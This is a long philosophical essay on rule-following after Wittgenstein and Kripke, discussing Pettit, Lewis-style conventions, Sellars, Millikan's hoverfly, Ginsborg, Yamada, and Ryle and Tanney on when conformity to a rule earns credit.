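Pettit asks how creatures like us could have come to follow rules. He imagines "humanoids", who are like human beings but don't yet follow rules, and asks what their ordinary dealings with one another would lead to. He focuses on rules for words such as "red" and "game", which people use but can't define.

For Pettit, following a rule means consciously and deliberately controlling what one does to conform to it, while knowing that one might fail. He allows that this control is often only on standby. A cowboy who strolls behind his cattle and sings still controls them if he would notice a stray and bring it back. Rosa, after twenty years of driving, has this kind of control over her stops.

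The first ability the humanoids need is one that they share with animals. A pigeon can learn to peck at triangular doors of any size or colour. Pettit calls this *sensitisation*. Something in the pigeon represents triangles, but it doesn't represent them *for* the pigeon, which can't think about triangularity and try to get it right. (An inner representation of the kind Fodor had in mind might be in a speaker in the same way.)

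Pettit then supposes that the humanoids are capable of *joint action*. Children between one and three already build towers together and protest when a partner stops helping. To look for a certain kind of animal with a friend, a humanoid has to think about that kind of animal and assume that her friend has the same kind in mind. A shared word will help, so Pettit invents "tigroo". If one of them says "tigroo" and the other doesn't see one, they so far have no reason to think either is mistaken, and they may give up and go home. In *Pettit's Wittgenstein*, Pettit describes each of them as playing a private game of spot-the-tigroo that she can't lose.

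Teaching changes this. A parent who teaches a child to recognise tigroos assumes that there is one thing for both of them to recognise. If they later disagree, they must conclude that one of them is too far away, has the sun in her eyes, or has poor sight. The obvious way to find out which is to ask other people. Whoever is in the minority will usually give way because the others' judgments are evidence about the animal, and not merely to keep the peace. Over time the humanoids learn which conditions lead people astray, and then they can spot a mistake without asking everyone else. Each of them is now trying to judge correctly, and knows that she might be wrong.

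This lets Pettit say that everyone might be wrong, because a hindrance could affect a whole generation and be discovered only later. His example is a recent suggestion that people became more sensitive to violet as they evolved, which would explain why painters hardly used it before the 1860s. Earlier generations would then have missed a colour that was there.

Alexander Miller has suggested that Pettit's account may be circular, because creatures who think that one of them must be mistaken seem to be following a rule already. Pettit answers that they don't have to think this, only be disposed to act as if it were true, for example by moving closer to look again. That removes the need for sophisticated thoughts, though Kripke's sceptic would ask which animals these dispositions are tracking.

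Pettit's story shows how people could have come to follow rules with the help of others, but not that this is the only way. He grants in a note that a solitary humanoid might notice that her own responses vary, work out what interferes with them, and try to judge as she would without the interference. He thinks this is conceivable but unlikely. So Ines could be a rule-follower on his account, though she would have to be very lucky.

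### Correctness as coordination

Some philosophers have tried to use game theory to explain what other people contribute to rule-following. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis studied *coordination problems*, in which people want to act in whatever way fits with what the others do. Drivers, for example, don't much care which side of the road they use, as long as they all use the same one. A convention is a regular solution to such a problem, usually one that people keep to because it worked last time. Sillari thinks following a rule consists in keeping to a convention of this kind. He agrees that Kripke's sceptic can raise his doubts about a community as well as about a person, since a community's past behaviour also fits many rules. But he thinks there is a plain fact about which actions get people what they want. A walker who goes the opposite way to the one a signpost shows will not reach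 the place where her friends are waiting.

People still have to understand "what we did last time" in the same way. Sillari treats this agreement as bedrock, the point at which Wittgenstein's rule-follower says that this is simply what he does and Lewis appeals to natural properties. So the theory explains why people who go on in similar ways have reason to keep to a rule together, but it assumes that they do go on in similar ways.

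Matthíasson develops the idea further, beginning with two people who want to have dinner together and don't care where. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Suppose both adopt the strategy of going anywhere until they meet, and after that going back to where they last met. The strategies are in *equilibrium*, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only her own. The strategy doesn't specify a restaurant, but once they have met, it determines where each should go on every later evening. This partly answers Wittgenstein's worry about the teacher who couldn't have thought of every step, because it shows that people can be committed to a step that none of them had in mind.

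He then imagines a game in which people answer the question "What is 68 + 57?" Again they score 1 if their answers match and 0 if they don't. Everyone answering 5 would be an equilibrium, and so would everyone answering 125. But people with ordinary schooling all judge that the answer is 125, so only that equilibrium is actual. There is a similar game for every pair of numbers, and Matthíasson identifies what a community means by "+" with the whole series of actual equilibria. Jones's answer is correct if it belongs to this series. Kripke's sceptic may ask whether she is really taking part in a practice of quadding, but Matthíasson replies that there is no such practice.

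Only *stable* judgements count towards the equilibrium. In an example that Matthíasson takes from Wilfrid Sellars, a man judges under electric light that a necktie is blue, then sees outdoors that it is green. Because of the way he learned colour words, he withdraws the first judgement and stands by the second, which is stable. This gives Matthíasson a reply to Hattiangadi. If an illusion makes everyone think that two lines are equal, they are all wrong, provided that they have learned to use rulers and would accept a ruler's measurement over their own eyes. If they had only ever judged length by eye, "equal in length" would mean something different in their language, and they would not be making a mistake.

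Matthíasson argues that the equilibrium makes an answer correct but doesn't guide anyone, because people just say what they judge to be right. He concludes, as Glüer and Wikforss do, that speaking a language at the most basic level isn't following rules. Ben, however, was following a rule when he braked at the red light, because he understood the rule and acted on it. He needed others to give words such as "red" and "stop" a settled meaning.

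He also argues that one person isn't enough. Suppose someone looks at a few samples of a colour and decides to call it "bleikr". If only her own dispositions determine what counts as bleikr, whatever she is disposed to say is correct. In a community she can be wrong, because her dispositions may not match everyone else's.

But Matthíasson's own necktie example weakens this argument. The man under the electric light was wrong by the standard of his own stable judgement, even if nobody disagreed with him. Ines can be wrong in the same way when she miscuts a notch that she would correct after checking the shells. Nothing could show her *stable* judgements to be mistaken, but on Matthíasson's account the same is true of a community's stable judgements, since they fix what its words mean. If he accepts this for a community, he needs a further reason to reject it for an individual.

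## Can training, purpose or a sense of what fits make someone a rule-follower?

Maya is two, and she says "red" when she sees a tomato or a fire engine. Her parents are pleased when she gets it right and correct her when she doesn't. She can't be consulting a rule, because she wouldn't understand one. But it is no coincidence that she uses the word much as other English speakers do. Several philosophers have tried to explain cases like Maya's as something between consulting a rule and merely conforming to it. They have appealed to training, biological purposes, and a learner's own sense of what it is right to say.

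### Sellars on patterns

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) arrived at his version through a regress argument. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), he considers the idea that learning a language is learning to obey its rules. A rule for using the word "red" has to mention that word, so it belongs to a second language, one in which people can talk about words. Maya would have to understand this second language before she could obey the rule. To learn that language she would have to obey its rules, which would take a third language, and so on, so she could never learn to speak.

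Sellars thinks it concedes too much to reply that Maya only learns to *conform* to the rules. A competent speaker says things because of how they fit into the language, and doesn't just happen to say what the rules allow. So he needs a sense in which someone can act because of a pattern without having it in mind.

He finds it in the dance of the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances, and its turns and wiggles direct other bees to the food. The bee presumably doesn't think of the whole dance and make each wiggle in order to complete it, but the wiggles aren't arranged by chance either. Bees dance this way now because groups of bees that did so in the past found food and survived. Each wiggle therefore occurs because of the pattern it belongs to, and we can explain this by citing only what earlier bees did and how it helped them.

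Sellars calls this *pattern-governed behaviour*. According to a 1974 definition that Auerbach quotes in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, such behaviour shows a pattern because something has reinforced the tendencies that fit the pattern and extinguished those that don't. Evolution shaped the bees' behaviour in this way, and Maya's parents are shaping hers.

A rule can apply to Maya before she is able to obey it. Sellars distinguishes rules of *action*, which are about what people ought to do, from rules of *criticism*, which are about how things ought to be. The rule that a clock ought to strike on the hour isn't an instruction to the clock, but it gives the owner a reason to adjust a slow one. Similarly, children ought to call red things "red", and Maya's parents act on this rule when they correct her. She doesn't know the rule, but it affects what she says through their corrections. Auerbach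 takes Sellars's main point to be that following a rule doesn't require intentionality, or thought directed at the rule. But Sellars himself said that someone *obeys* a rule only if she can also think about it and judge performances by it, as Maya will be able to when she is older.

It is hard to say which pattern Maya's training has selected, because her parents have corrected her a few hundred times at most, and those lessons fit many patterns, just as the pupil's exercises up to 1000 did. Appealing to the pattern her parents had in mind doesn't settle the matter, since Kripke's sceptic will ask what makes it true that they had that one in mind. Nor does it help with the bees' dance, which nobody had in mind. Gauker (2025) complains more generally that Sellars doesn't clearly explain the rule-governed moves and transitions that are supposed to give words their meaning. Brandom, who builds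 on Sellars, looks for the answer in how people treat one another's performances, while Ruth Millikan looks to natural selection.

### Millikan's hoverfly

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their purpose, because pumping is how earlier hearts helped animals survive. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that rule-following rests on purposes of this kind. She appeals to something so far from the mind to avoid a regress like the one about Rosa's dashboard card. If Rosa had to represent every purpose to herself, she would need a further purpose to use each representation in one way rather than another. So some of her purposes must be ones she doesn't represent.

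Millikan's main example is a fly. Male hoverflies of many species hover in one spot and dart after any female that passes. A male doesn't chase the female directly. He turns away from her and accelerates in a straight line that will cross her path. According to the biologists Collett and Land, he turns by this formula:

turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

The angle is how far the female's image is from the centre of his retina, in degrees, and the angular velocity is how fast the image is crossing the retina, in degrees per second. If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, the formula gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he turns 130° in the opposite direction. The formula works because female hoverflies are much alike. He first sees them from about 0.7 metres away, they cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he always accelerates at 30–35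 metres per second squared. He makes the same turn for dried peas and flying blocks of wood.

Probably nothing in the fly represents this formula. Millikan still thinks that conforming to it is one of the fly's biological purposes, because he inherited his steering mechanism from males who found mates by conforming to it. A fly shows *competence* when his mechanism works in the way that brought his ancestors success. If a gust of wind blows him round to the right heading, he conforms to the formula only by accident. A blind male still has the purpose, although he has no disposition to make the turns. All hoverflies are disposed to squash when someone steps on them, but squashing isn't one of their purposes. A fly's purposes therefore set a standard that his dispositions can fail to meet, and such a standard was hard to get from the dispositional answer to Kripke.

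Millikan then invents a rival rule in the style of quus. Suppose that no male has ever met a female whose image crossed his retina, in one particular direction, at between 500° and 510° per second. The *quoverfly rule* requires him to stay where he is in that case and to make the usual turn in all others. It fits every successful chase in the history of the species. But Millikan denies that males succeeded *because* they conformed to it, since the exception does nothing to explain their success, just as her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red. Even if all hoverflies had a blind spot for exactly those speeds, so that their dispositions fit the quoverfly rule perfectly, she would say that a male that stayed put was failing to do what he is supposed to do. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare apply the argument to Kripke's example. Following the quus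 rule isn't one of our biological purposes, because it isn't what helped our predecessors to survive.

It is less clear that selection rules out the rival. Imagine two populations of hoverflies. Males in one turn by the formula at every speed, and males in the other have always had the blind spot. No female has ever produced an image in the critical range, so no male has lost a mate because of the blind spot, and the two populations have done equally well. Millikan points out that staying put at those speeds never helped a male to reproduce, but neither did turning. The history of selection therefore doesn't favour either rule here, and she has to rely on the plain formula being simpler.

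Millikan openly assumes that the exception is objectively a complication, which depends on a distinction like Lewis's between natural properties and artificially assembled ones. Boghossian's doubt about whether mathematical functions can be natural in this sense therefore applies to her answer too. But selection lets her say that a whole species can fall short of its own rule, as the flies with the blind spot do, and Lewis's view doesn't obviously allow for this.

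Male hoverflies turn by the formula in order to conform to a further rule, "If you see a female, catch it". They conform to this rule much less reliably, because success also depends on the wind and on the female. They conform far more reliably to a rule to dart after anything that looks the right size, including birds and planes. But Millikan says that conforming to that rule isn't one of their purposes, since their ancestors reproduced only when they caught females. So how often a creature conforms to a rule doesn't settle whether it has the purpose of conforming to it.

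People aren't born knowing how to add, so Millikan also has to explain how a creature can acquire purposes by learning. Rats inherit a rule of avoiding whatever tastes like something they ate before falling ill. A rat that falls ill after eating soap therefore acquires the purpose of avoiding what tastes like soap, even if no rat has ever fallen ill after eating soap before. It acquires this purpose even if the soap was harmless and an infection made it ill, because the purpose follows from the inherited rule and what happened to the rat. Millikan thinks that people also inherit some very general rules for forming concepts, and that these rules, together with ordinary lessons in arithmetic, give them the purpose of adding when they see "+". She leaves it to psychologists to find out what the inherited rules are.

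We would need to know what the inherited rules are to decide whether Lena, who had the same lessons as Omar, made a mistake when she wrote 1004 after 1000. If the inherited rules lead everyone from those lessons to "add 2", then Lena had the purpose of adding 2 all along, and something went wrong in her. If they allow more than one result, she may have been following a rule of her own.

### Ginsborg on what comes next

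A hoverfly presumably has no idea that one turn is right and another wrong. Ginsborg thinks this kind of idea comes before any grasp of rules. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), she imagines a child who has learned to count by twos and says "42" after "40". Someone asks the child whether she should have said "43" instead. If she had learned by adding, she could answer that 40 plus 2 is 42. But suppose she learned by practising the series and has never heard of adding. She can't give that reason, but she may still insist that 42 is right because it comes next after the numbers she has been saying.

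Ginsborg calls this kind of correctness *primitive normativity*. It is primitive because the child doesn't work out what is correct from a rule she already understands. Ginsborg explains what Jones means by "plus" in the same way. Jones means addition if she is disposed to answer "125" to "68 plus 57" and, when she does, takes this answer to be appropriate given how she has used "plus" before. As Reiland explains the view, Jones's disposition determines which rule she is following, and she differs from a machine that gives the same answers blindly because she takes her answer to be correct.

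Wittgenstein's pupil is a problem for this view, because he finds 1004 as fitting as the child finds 42. If correctness were only a matter of what seems to fit, he would have made no mistake. Even if 1002 really does fit what he wrote before and 1004 doesn't, numbers resemble one another in endless ways, and the pupil would seemingly have to grasp the rule already to know which resemblance matters here. *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity* (2015) distinguishes a "no conception" version of Ginsborg's idea from a "local conception" version and rejects the former. On the local version, the child presumably has some understanding of why 42 is right after 40, though she doesn't yet understand the general rule. This is a more believable description of a learner, but it assumes some of the understanding that Ginsborg wanted to explain.

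Ginsborg replies that the pupil goes wrong by failing to accord with *what he did before*, and that this is a more basic failure than breaking a rule. If so, the child can take 42 to be right without first choosing a respect in which it resembles the earlier numbers. A sceptic might reinterpret correctness itself, suggesting that the child takes 42 to be *quorrect*, which means correct until a certain date and not correct afterwards. According to Reiland, Ginsborg answers that correctness is a special case that the sceptic can't treat in this way. He thinks she needs to say more, and suggests that the concept of correctness could be innate and have an evolutionary explanation.

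Ginsborg's reply answers the charge of circularity better than it handles the case of the pupil. People can often hear that a note is wrong before they know anything about harmony, so a child may well find 42 right before she can say why. But something has to make 1002 the number that accords with what the pupil did before. If that something is what learners are disposed to write, Ginsborg has to set aside what this pupil is disposed to write. Reiland reports that she appeals to ideal conditions, and that Miller objects to this appeal much as he and Sultanescu object to Warren's appeal to normal situations.

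Reiland argues that lying poses a further problem for the view. Suppose someone sees what she takes to be a table and calls it an artwork to deceive a friend. She uses "artwork" with its usual meaning, but she doesn't take the word to fit what she sees. He concludes that the view is more promising for thought and for activities such as continuing a series than for speech.

### Yamada on luck and habit

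Yamada asks when a person's observing a rule could explain why she conformed to it, and he doesn't require her to find anything fitting. His example comes from *The Merchant of Venice*, in which Bassanio can marry Portia only if he opens the box that contains her portrait. Suppose he decides on a whim that the portrait is in the lead box, opens it, and finds the portrait there. His belief was true by luck, so we can't explain his success by saying that he was observing the rule "if a box contains Portia's portrait, open it". We could if he had *known* where the portrait was. If he had known, but Portia had then secretly moved the portrait, he would have opened the wrong box but would still have been observing the rule, because the portrait was in the lead box when he became disposed to open it.

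Yamada generalises this into two necessary conditions for observing a rule of the form "if C, do A":

1. Some state of the person disposes her to do A, and it does so because, when she acquired this disposition, being in that state went reliably with C's being true.
2. If she believed that C was true, this belief would dispose her to do A.

The state in the first condition doesn't have to be a belief. When Yamada wants to say something, he raises his hand, usually without first forming the belief that he wants to speak. The person doesn't have to represent the rule either, so speakers can observe rules of grammar that they can't state. The second condition rules out sweating as rule-following. A mechanism makes people sweat in response to temperature, but merely believing that it is hot doesn't make anyone sweat.

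The woman who drops her change into a jar meets both conditions. Seeing the jar makes her reach for her change because, when she formed the habit, she saw the jar only when it was there. She would also be inclined to reach for her change if the lights were out and she believed she was next to the jar. But a man who bites his nails when he is anxious also meets the first condition, since his anxiety makes him do it and of course he is in that state only when he is anxious. He fails the second if he usually stops when he notices his anxiety, but seems to meet it if noticing makes him bite more. It would be strange if his reaction to noticing settled whether he was observing a rule to bite his nails when anxious, and strange to think that he had such a rule at all.

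Yamada might say that the nail-biter fails the first condition, because his anxiety doesn't make him bite *because* biting goes with being anxious. But it is just as doubtful that wanting to speak makes Yamada raise his hand because raising it goes with wanting to speak. Similarly, Yamada discusses people who are afraid of spiders, who seem to meet both conditions for observing a rule to feel fear when a spider is nearby. He leaves open whether they observe one. Since he offers only necessary conditions, these cases show that his account is incomplete, which he accepts.

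*Following Rules of Nature, not the Pedestrian Muse* argues that the second condition isn't even necessary. Yamada had imagined Vaclav, who lives in communist Czechoslovakia and has a rule of beating up undercover agents. In the paper's version, Vaclav spots agents by instinct and hits them without thinking, but he is so melancholy that if he ever consciously thought "there is an agent", he would feel too sorry for the agent to hit him. He still seems to be observing his rule. The example is far-fetched, but a pianist who plays trills perfectly might also stumble if she thought "here comes a trill". Yamada has a possible answer, because he allows that something can interfere with a disposition. If a baker believes that his dough needs a warmer place, but the phone rings before he can move it, his belief still disposed him to move it. Perhaps Vaclav's belief would likewise dispose him to hit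 the agent, but his pity would stop him.

### A dog, a child and a duplicate

Millikan discusses a circus poodle that rides a bicycle. None of its ancestors did this, but the poodle learned to ride by using the mechanisms it inherited for getting its dinner, so she thinks it rides on purpose, though it may make the audience laugh by accident. Sellars would call the riding pattern-governed, since a trainer reinforced it. The poodle also seems to meet Yamada's conditions for observing a rule to ride when the trainer gives a signal, if dogs can believe that someone has given one. Of the four, only Ginsborg gives a clear reason to say that the poodle isn't following a rule. It may want to stay upright and get fed, but nothing it does suggests that it takes pedalling to be *correct*. Ryle contrasted the circus seal with the army recruit for a similar reason.

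The child who counts by twos can pass all four tests, though Sellars wouldn't yet say that she obeys a rule. If she accepted 43 when someone suggested it, and would have accepted 57 too, she would no longer count as following a rule on Ginsborg's account, even though she might still have been trained to say 42 and have the purpose of saying it. Teachers seem to think about it this way too, because a child who will agree to any number hasn't yet grasped the idea of counting by twos.

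In a case adapted from Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and by coincidence produces an exact duplicate of Rosa. The duplicate drives to the junction, stops at the stop sign and, if a passenger asks why, says that the law requires it. For Millikan, purposes come from history, so the duplicate has none and her behavior merely coincides with the rule. Nobody has trained her, so she isn't pattern-governed in Sellars's sense. She also fails Yamada's first condition, because seeing a stop sign disposes her to brake only because of the lightning, not because seeing one has ever been correlated with one being there. The duplicate does better on Ginsborg's account, because she does take stopping to be right. She seems to remember earlier stops, but there are none for this one to fit until she has driven through a few more junctions.

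It is hard to believe that Rosa is following the rule and her duplicate isn't, when the duplicate would be just as annoyed with herself for rolling over the line. Someone who thinks that history matters could reply that we are used to judging creatures with histories, so our intuitions about a duplicate without one are weak evidence. But a driving examiner would pass the duplicate, and if he later learned that she came from a swamp, it isn't obvious that he should take away her licence.

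## When is conformity enough?

If a candidate in a driving test stops at the stop sign and gives way when she should, the examiner will usually pass her without asking whether she went over the rules in her head. Ryle and Tanney think that doing what a rule requires is often enough for people to give someone credit, and that consulting the rule is a separate accomplishment.

### Practice before codification

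Ryle wrote in 1946, in a passage Tanney quotes, "There were reasoners before Aristotle and strategists before Clausewitz." Aristotle founded the formal study of logic, and Clausewitz, a Prussian general, wrote a famous book on war. Ryle's point is that they could extract rules from what people did only because people already reasoned and fought in accordance with them. If nobody could have reasoned well without consulting the rules of logic, Aristotle would have had no good reasoning to study.

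Tanney gives the example of a cook who tosses a little milk into her oatmeal cookies by intuition. Someone could measure the milk and write the amount down for people without her talent. Suppose her nephew does this, and his recipe calls for one tablespoon. He has to judge what his readers need to know, and he leaves out how she holds the spoon. His recipe states a standard that her baking met before he wrote it.

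Ryle makes a similar point about maps. A villager can walk to the church without thinking and lead a stranger there. But if someone hands him a map of his own village, with compass bearings and a scale, he has to learn a new skill, and he may be bad at it (Tanney, *Gilbert Ryle*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Once someone has written a rule down, people can use it to teach beginners, check results or guide what they do. Tanney (2017), in *Gilbert Ryle on Propositions, Propositional Attitudes, and Theoretical Knowledge*, calls this a second-order activity, which sometimes helps people do the original activity well.

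"Knowing the rules" can therefore mean two things, and Tanney (2009), in *Real rules*, accuses philosophers of confusing them. Greta knows the rule about milk in the sense that Paul can work it out from her baking, whereas Paul knows it in the sense that he can look it up. If we confuse the two, we may think that Greta must be looking something up too, perhaps in an unwritten recipe. The most extreme form of this confusion is the idea that the *real* rule exists apart from any expression of it, and that anyone who grasps it has no rational option but to do as it requires. Wright describes a similar attitude to mathematics and logic as "a kind of cavalier realism", on which someone who draws an inference is tracing steps that are already there. Tanney objects that it is a mystery how such a rule could guide anyone, and how we could tell who had grasped it.

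Ryle says only that practice comes before codification *in some cases*. When Sweden switched to driving on the right in September 1967, the written rule came first, and drivers had to learn it before they could conform to it reliably. But the regress argument applies to them as well, since they had to be able to act on the new rule without consulting another rule about how to use it.

### Applying a criterion without reciting it

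Ryle thought that something can meet a standard without showing intelligence. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, point to a passage in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) where he says that we don't call a clock that keeps good time or a well-drilled circus seal intelligent. For Ryle, an intelligent person applies criteria as well as satisfying them.

For Ryle, an agent applies a criterion when she is trying to get things right, and is ready to notice and correct her lapses, to improve on her successes and to learn from other people's examples. She doesn't have to recite the criterion first and then do what it says, as the intellectualism that Ryle opposed would require. Greta applies a criterion when she sees that her dough is too dry and adds a few more drops of milk, even if she couldn't say how wet dough ought to be.

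Reciting a rule may show very little. Ryle says that a child who can only go through his multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them. He should also be able to say how many toes there are in a room with six people. For Ryle, learning prepares someone for situations that differ from the ones in the lessons.

None of this has to be slow. Bäckström and Gustafsson point out that Ryle counts a tennis player as thinking when he attends to the game and uses what he has learned, although he would have to stop playing to *reflect*. A person can also exercise the same skill in quite different activities. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch, a knot sailors use, exercises this knowledge when she ties one, sees what a beginner is doing wrong, or works out from a failed knot where the mistake was.

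### Tanney's strict sense of "following"

Suppose Paul now bakes from his recipe. He and Greta each add a tablespoon of milk, but Paul looks at the card first. Tanney suggests in "Ryle's Regress" that we reserve the phrase "following a rule" for cases like Paul's, in which consulting the rule is part of what the person does.

She lists what we would point to if asked why we describe Paul this way. The card expresses the rule, and Paul consults it and applies it to the bowl in front of him. He can also get either step wrong, for example by reading the abbreviation for a tablespoon as a teaspoon, or by forgetting that he is making a double batch. Paul may tell us that he is following the recipe, but he doesn't have to, because telling us is a further action.

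This is close to Wittgenstein's test in the Blue Book, that an expression of the rule forms part of the process, and much narrower than most philosophers' use of "following". In Tanney's sense, Greta isn't following a rule about milk, and Rosa isn't following a rule when she stops at a familiar sign while thinking about dinner. Tanney acknowledges in a footnote that Wittgenstein and Ryle also seem to allow a wider sense, in which someone can follow a rule by performing intelligently without consulting any statement of it.

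She separates the two because we usually care about only one of them. In her encyclopedia article on Ryle, she says that using an expression of a rule to guide one's performance is a separate skill, which we only sometimes demand. If a mathematics exam requires pupils to show their work, a pupil who writes down only the correct answer loses marks. Greta's guests don't demand this skill of her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article also reports that in 1950 Ryle compared applying criteria to make sure of success with showing a ticket to make sure of one's right to travel by rail. A passenger needs a ticket, but it would be a mistake to list the ticket alongside the pistons and levers that move the train. Tanney adds that listing a person's reasons alongside the processes that move her body is a similar mistake.

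The comparison works better for Greta than for Paul. We can use the recipe to show that Greta added the right amount, though it had no part in her adding it. But if Paul's card had said two tablespoons, he would have added two. When someone follows a rule in Tanney's strict sense, an expression of the rule does seem to be among the causes of what she does, as it was for Quine's Danish schoolboys.

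### What conformity is enough for

Sam has never baked anything. While reaching across the counter for the salt, he knocks over a jug, and a tablespoon of milk splashes into a bowl of dough that happens to need exactly that much. The cookies are as good as Greta's and Paul's. All three conformed to the instruction to add a tablespoon of milk, but we would credit only Greta and Paul with knowing how much to add.

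In the same footnote of "Ryle's Regress", Tanney says of such cases that acting in accordance with a performance rule "will sometimes suffice for deeming his action intelligent". It won't suffice if, for example, the action comes about by accident. So conformity can be enough for *credit*, meaning that we may call Greta's action intelligent and say that she has the ability. It isn't enough for *following* in Tanney's strict sense, since Greta hasn't consulted anything.

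Tanney's claim is modest. She mentions accident only as an example of what can go wrong, and she says she hasn't discussed the relevant considerations. In the encyclopedia article, she says that satisfying the criteria is "often enough", and in 2017 she says that consulting the rules is often unnecessary. She never says that conformity is enough for credit whenever it isn't accidental. That would be false, since it is no accident that a well-made clock keeps good time, but we don't credit the clock with following a rule.

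Ryle says that satisfying criteria isn't enough to make something intelligent, while Tanney says that it is often enough to earn a person credit. These claims can both be true because we take a lot for granted about people. When Greta's cookies turn out well, we assume that she was trying to make cookies and would have noticed if the dough had been too wet. In her summary of Bäckström and Gustafsson, Tanney says that the question "why did you do it like that?" is relevant to a thoughtful performance, even when the answer is that it was a mistake. There is no point in asking a clock this, even though it also conforms. Such questions usually make sense for people, so conformity is often enough to credit them without asking each time.

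Further tests are therefore needed only to settle particular doubts that have come up, and an agent can earn credit without passing all of them. A guest who enjoys Sam's cookies may assume that he can bake. If Paul then mentions the jug, the guest has a reason for doubt, and she can settle it by asking Sam to make another batch. She has no such reason to test Greta, and she needn't first rule out that Greta has a secret policy of using a whole cup of milk after next Easter.

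This point fits what Tanney says about knowing French, though she doesn't put it in quite this way. She compares telling you that someone knows French to handing you a ticket that entitles you to draw various conclusions, for instance that he will understand what he reads in *Le Monde*. There are countless exceptions, such as her husband John, who could translate an article about monetary policy without being able to draw the conclusions from it that he could draw from one about politics. We learn to recognise exceptions as they come up, rather than learning a full list before we use the word "knows". Wittgenstein's notion of a *criterion* is similar. A criterion is a ground for applying a word that is part of the word's meaning, though further facts can defeat it.

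On this view, Omar's teacher doesn't have to test him at 10,000 unless something suggests that he will depart from "add 2" there. The view implies that she can credit Omar with following the rule without having an answer to Kripke's sceptic, but it doesn't provide one.

### Children, dogs and full members

Tanney's puppy, Rasteau, learned within a few days to sit when she told him to. In a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, she says that nobody should doubt that Rasteau knows he should sit. John, unlike Rasteau, can learn from diagrams and written instructions, teach other people and justify what he does. She credits both with knowledge, but by different standards.

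In an earlier exchange with the British philosopher David Papineau, Tanney had considered what animals lack. The two disagree in *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney, 1999) about whether science can account for the norms of thought. Tanney distinguishes someone who makes a move in a game accidentally from someone who makes it *because* it is a move in the game. To decide whether a person conforms to the rules by accident, through training or because of following them, we normally ask whether it makes sense to see the person as grasping the rules. We usually decide this by finding out whether the person can appeal to the rules to justify or explain what they did.

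Animals and small children can't do this. Tanney accepts them as "fledgling members" of our practices of giving reasons, because their behaviour can fit a rational pattern, sometimes as a result of training. But they are not *responsible* to the norms, even if they are in some sense responsive to them.

This requires more than the later footnote does. The simplest explanation is that Tanney is answering a different question. In 1999 she asks who counts as a full participant, someone we can hold to account for her reasons, while the footnote is about when an action deserves to be called intelligent. Greta might be unable to say anything useful about milk and still deserve credit for her cookies. But if she could never give a reason for anything she did, we would find it hard to treat her as fully responsible for her actions.

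Asking people for their reasons is also an imperfect test, since they are often wrong about them, but Tanney thinks their answers still matter. In her example, Adolphe, the hero of a novel by Benjamin Constant, deceives himself by blaming his lack of worldly success on his relationship with Ellénore. His explanation is false, but we can't make sense of how he behaves towards her without it. Similarly, if Greta sincerely but wrongly says that she uses two tablespoons of milk, she will still teach her grandchildren to use two.

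Full participants can also break the rules without dropping out of the practice. A baseball player who makes an error is still playing baseball, and someone who reasons badly is still reasoning. Tanney infers that norms can't be strict conditions for taking part, because if they were, irrational actions and false beliefs would be impossible. It also follows that people don't need to conform perfectly to be credited with following a rule, just as Greta can burn a batch and still be a good baker.

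### Is an explanation still owed?

We may have no doubt that Greta can bake and still wonder how she does it. People knew that willow bark relieved pain long before anyone could explain why, and the question was worth asking. Tanney's remarks help us decide when to ask for more *evidence* of an ability, but someone who wants an *explanation* of it may feel that Tanney has changed the subject.

Tanney reports that Wright has for many years expressed frustration at Wittgenstein's "quietism", by which Wright means Wittgenstein's refusal to give substantive answers to the problems that his own remarks on rules seem to raise. Tanney defends the refusal, arguing that the problems rest on assumptions Wittgenstein rejected.

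*Playing the Rule-following Game* (2000) presents a dilemma for anyone who explains why someone like Greta reasons well by saying that she knows, perhaps tacitly, the norms of good reasoning. Either this explanation leads to Ryle's regress, or, as with Fodor's inner rules, the norms stop functioning as norms and there is no point in saying that she knows them.

Papineau tries to explain norms without starting from other norms. He thinks truth is an ordinary descriptive property, like the speed of a car. In his view, people ought to form their beliefs carefully only because truth has moral value or because they happen to want it. In one of his examples, an elderly man avoids evidence about his risk of cancer because he doesn't want to be upset. Papineau doesn't think it's obvious that the man is doing anything wrong.

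Tanney replies that wanting the truth can't be what makes someone's beliefs answerable to it. A woman who wants the truth will stop visiting her astrologer only if she comes to believe that horoscopes are unreliable. But that belief must already be answerable to the truth, or it wouldn't explain why she stopped. So when we explain actions by what people want and believe, we already assume that their beliefs are answerable to the truth. Tanney concludes that any account of acting rationally will be circular, because our way of explaining actions already presupposes rationality.

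This is a good argument against explanations that begin with what a person knows or wants, but it is less clear that it works against Pettit, whose humanoids don't yet follow rules, or against Millikan, who begins with natural selection. Papineau gives Tanney some support against Millikan, which is surprising because he accepts the same kind of theory as Millikan about what beliefs represent. He denies that biological purposes imply anything about what people ought to do. Even if our knuckles evolved for hitting people, he says, it doesn't follow that we ought to hit anyone.

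Even so, psychologists could discover a great deal about how Greta judges the wetness of her dough, and Tanney has no reason to object. Their discoveries would explain her ability without showing that her guests were too quick to credit her with it.

### Has the distinction only changed its name?

A critic might object that Tanney has only changed the terminology. In her strict sense, neither Greta nor Sam follows a rule, but she still needs to distinguish between them. Most philosophers would do so by saying that Greta follows the rule and Sam merely conforms to it. If Tanney says instead that Sam's conformity is accidental and Greta's isn't, she seems to be making the same distinction.

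The critic is right about the word "following", and Tanney more or less grants this in her footnote, where she recognises the wider sense. But on her approach, there may be no single ingredient that distinguishes Greta's case from mere conformity, whereas Yamada's question about what is left when we subtract the rising arm suggests that there is one. Similarly, a road is clear because there are no floods, fallen trees or sheep in the way, not because it contains something that blocked roads lack.

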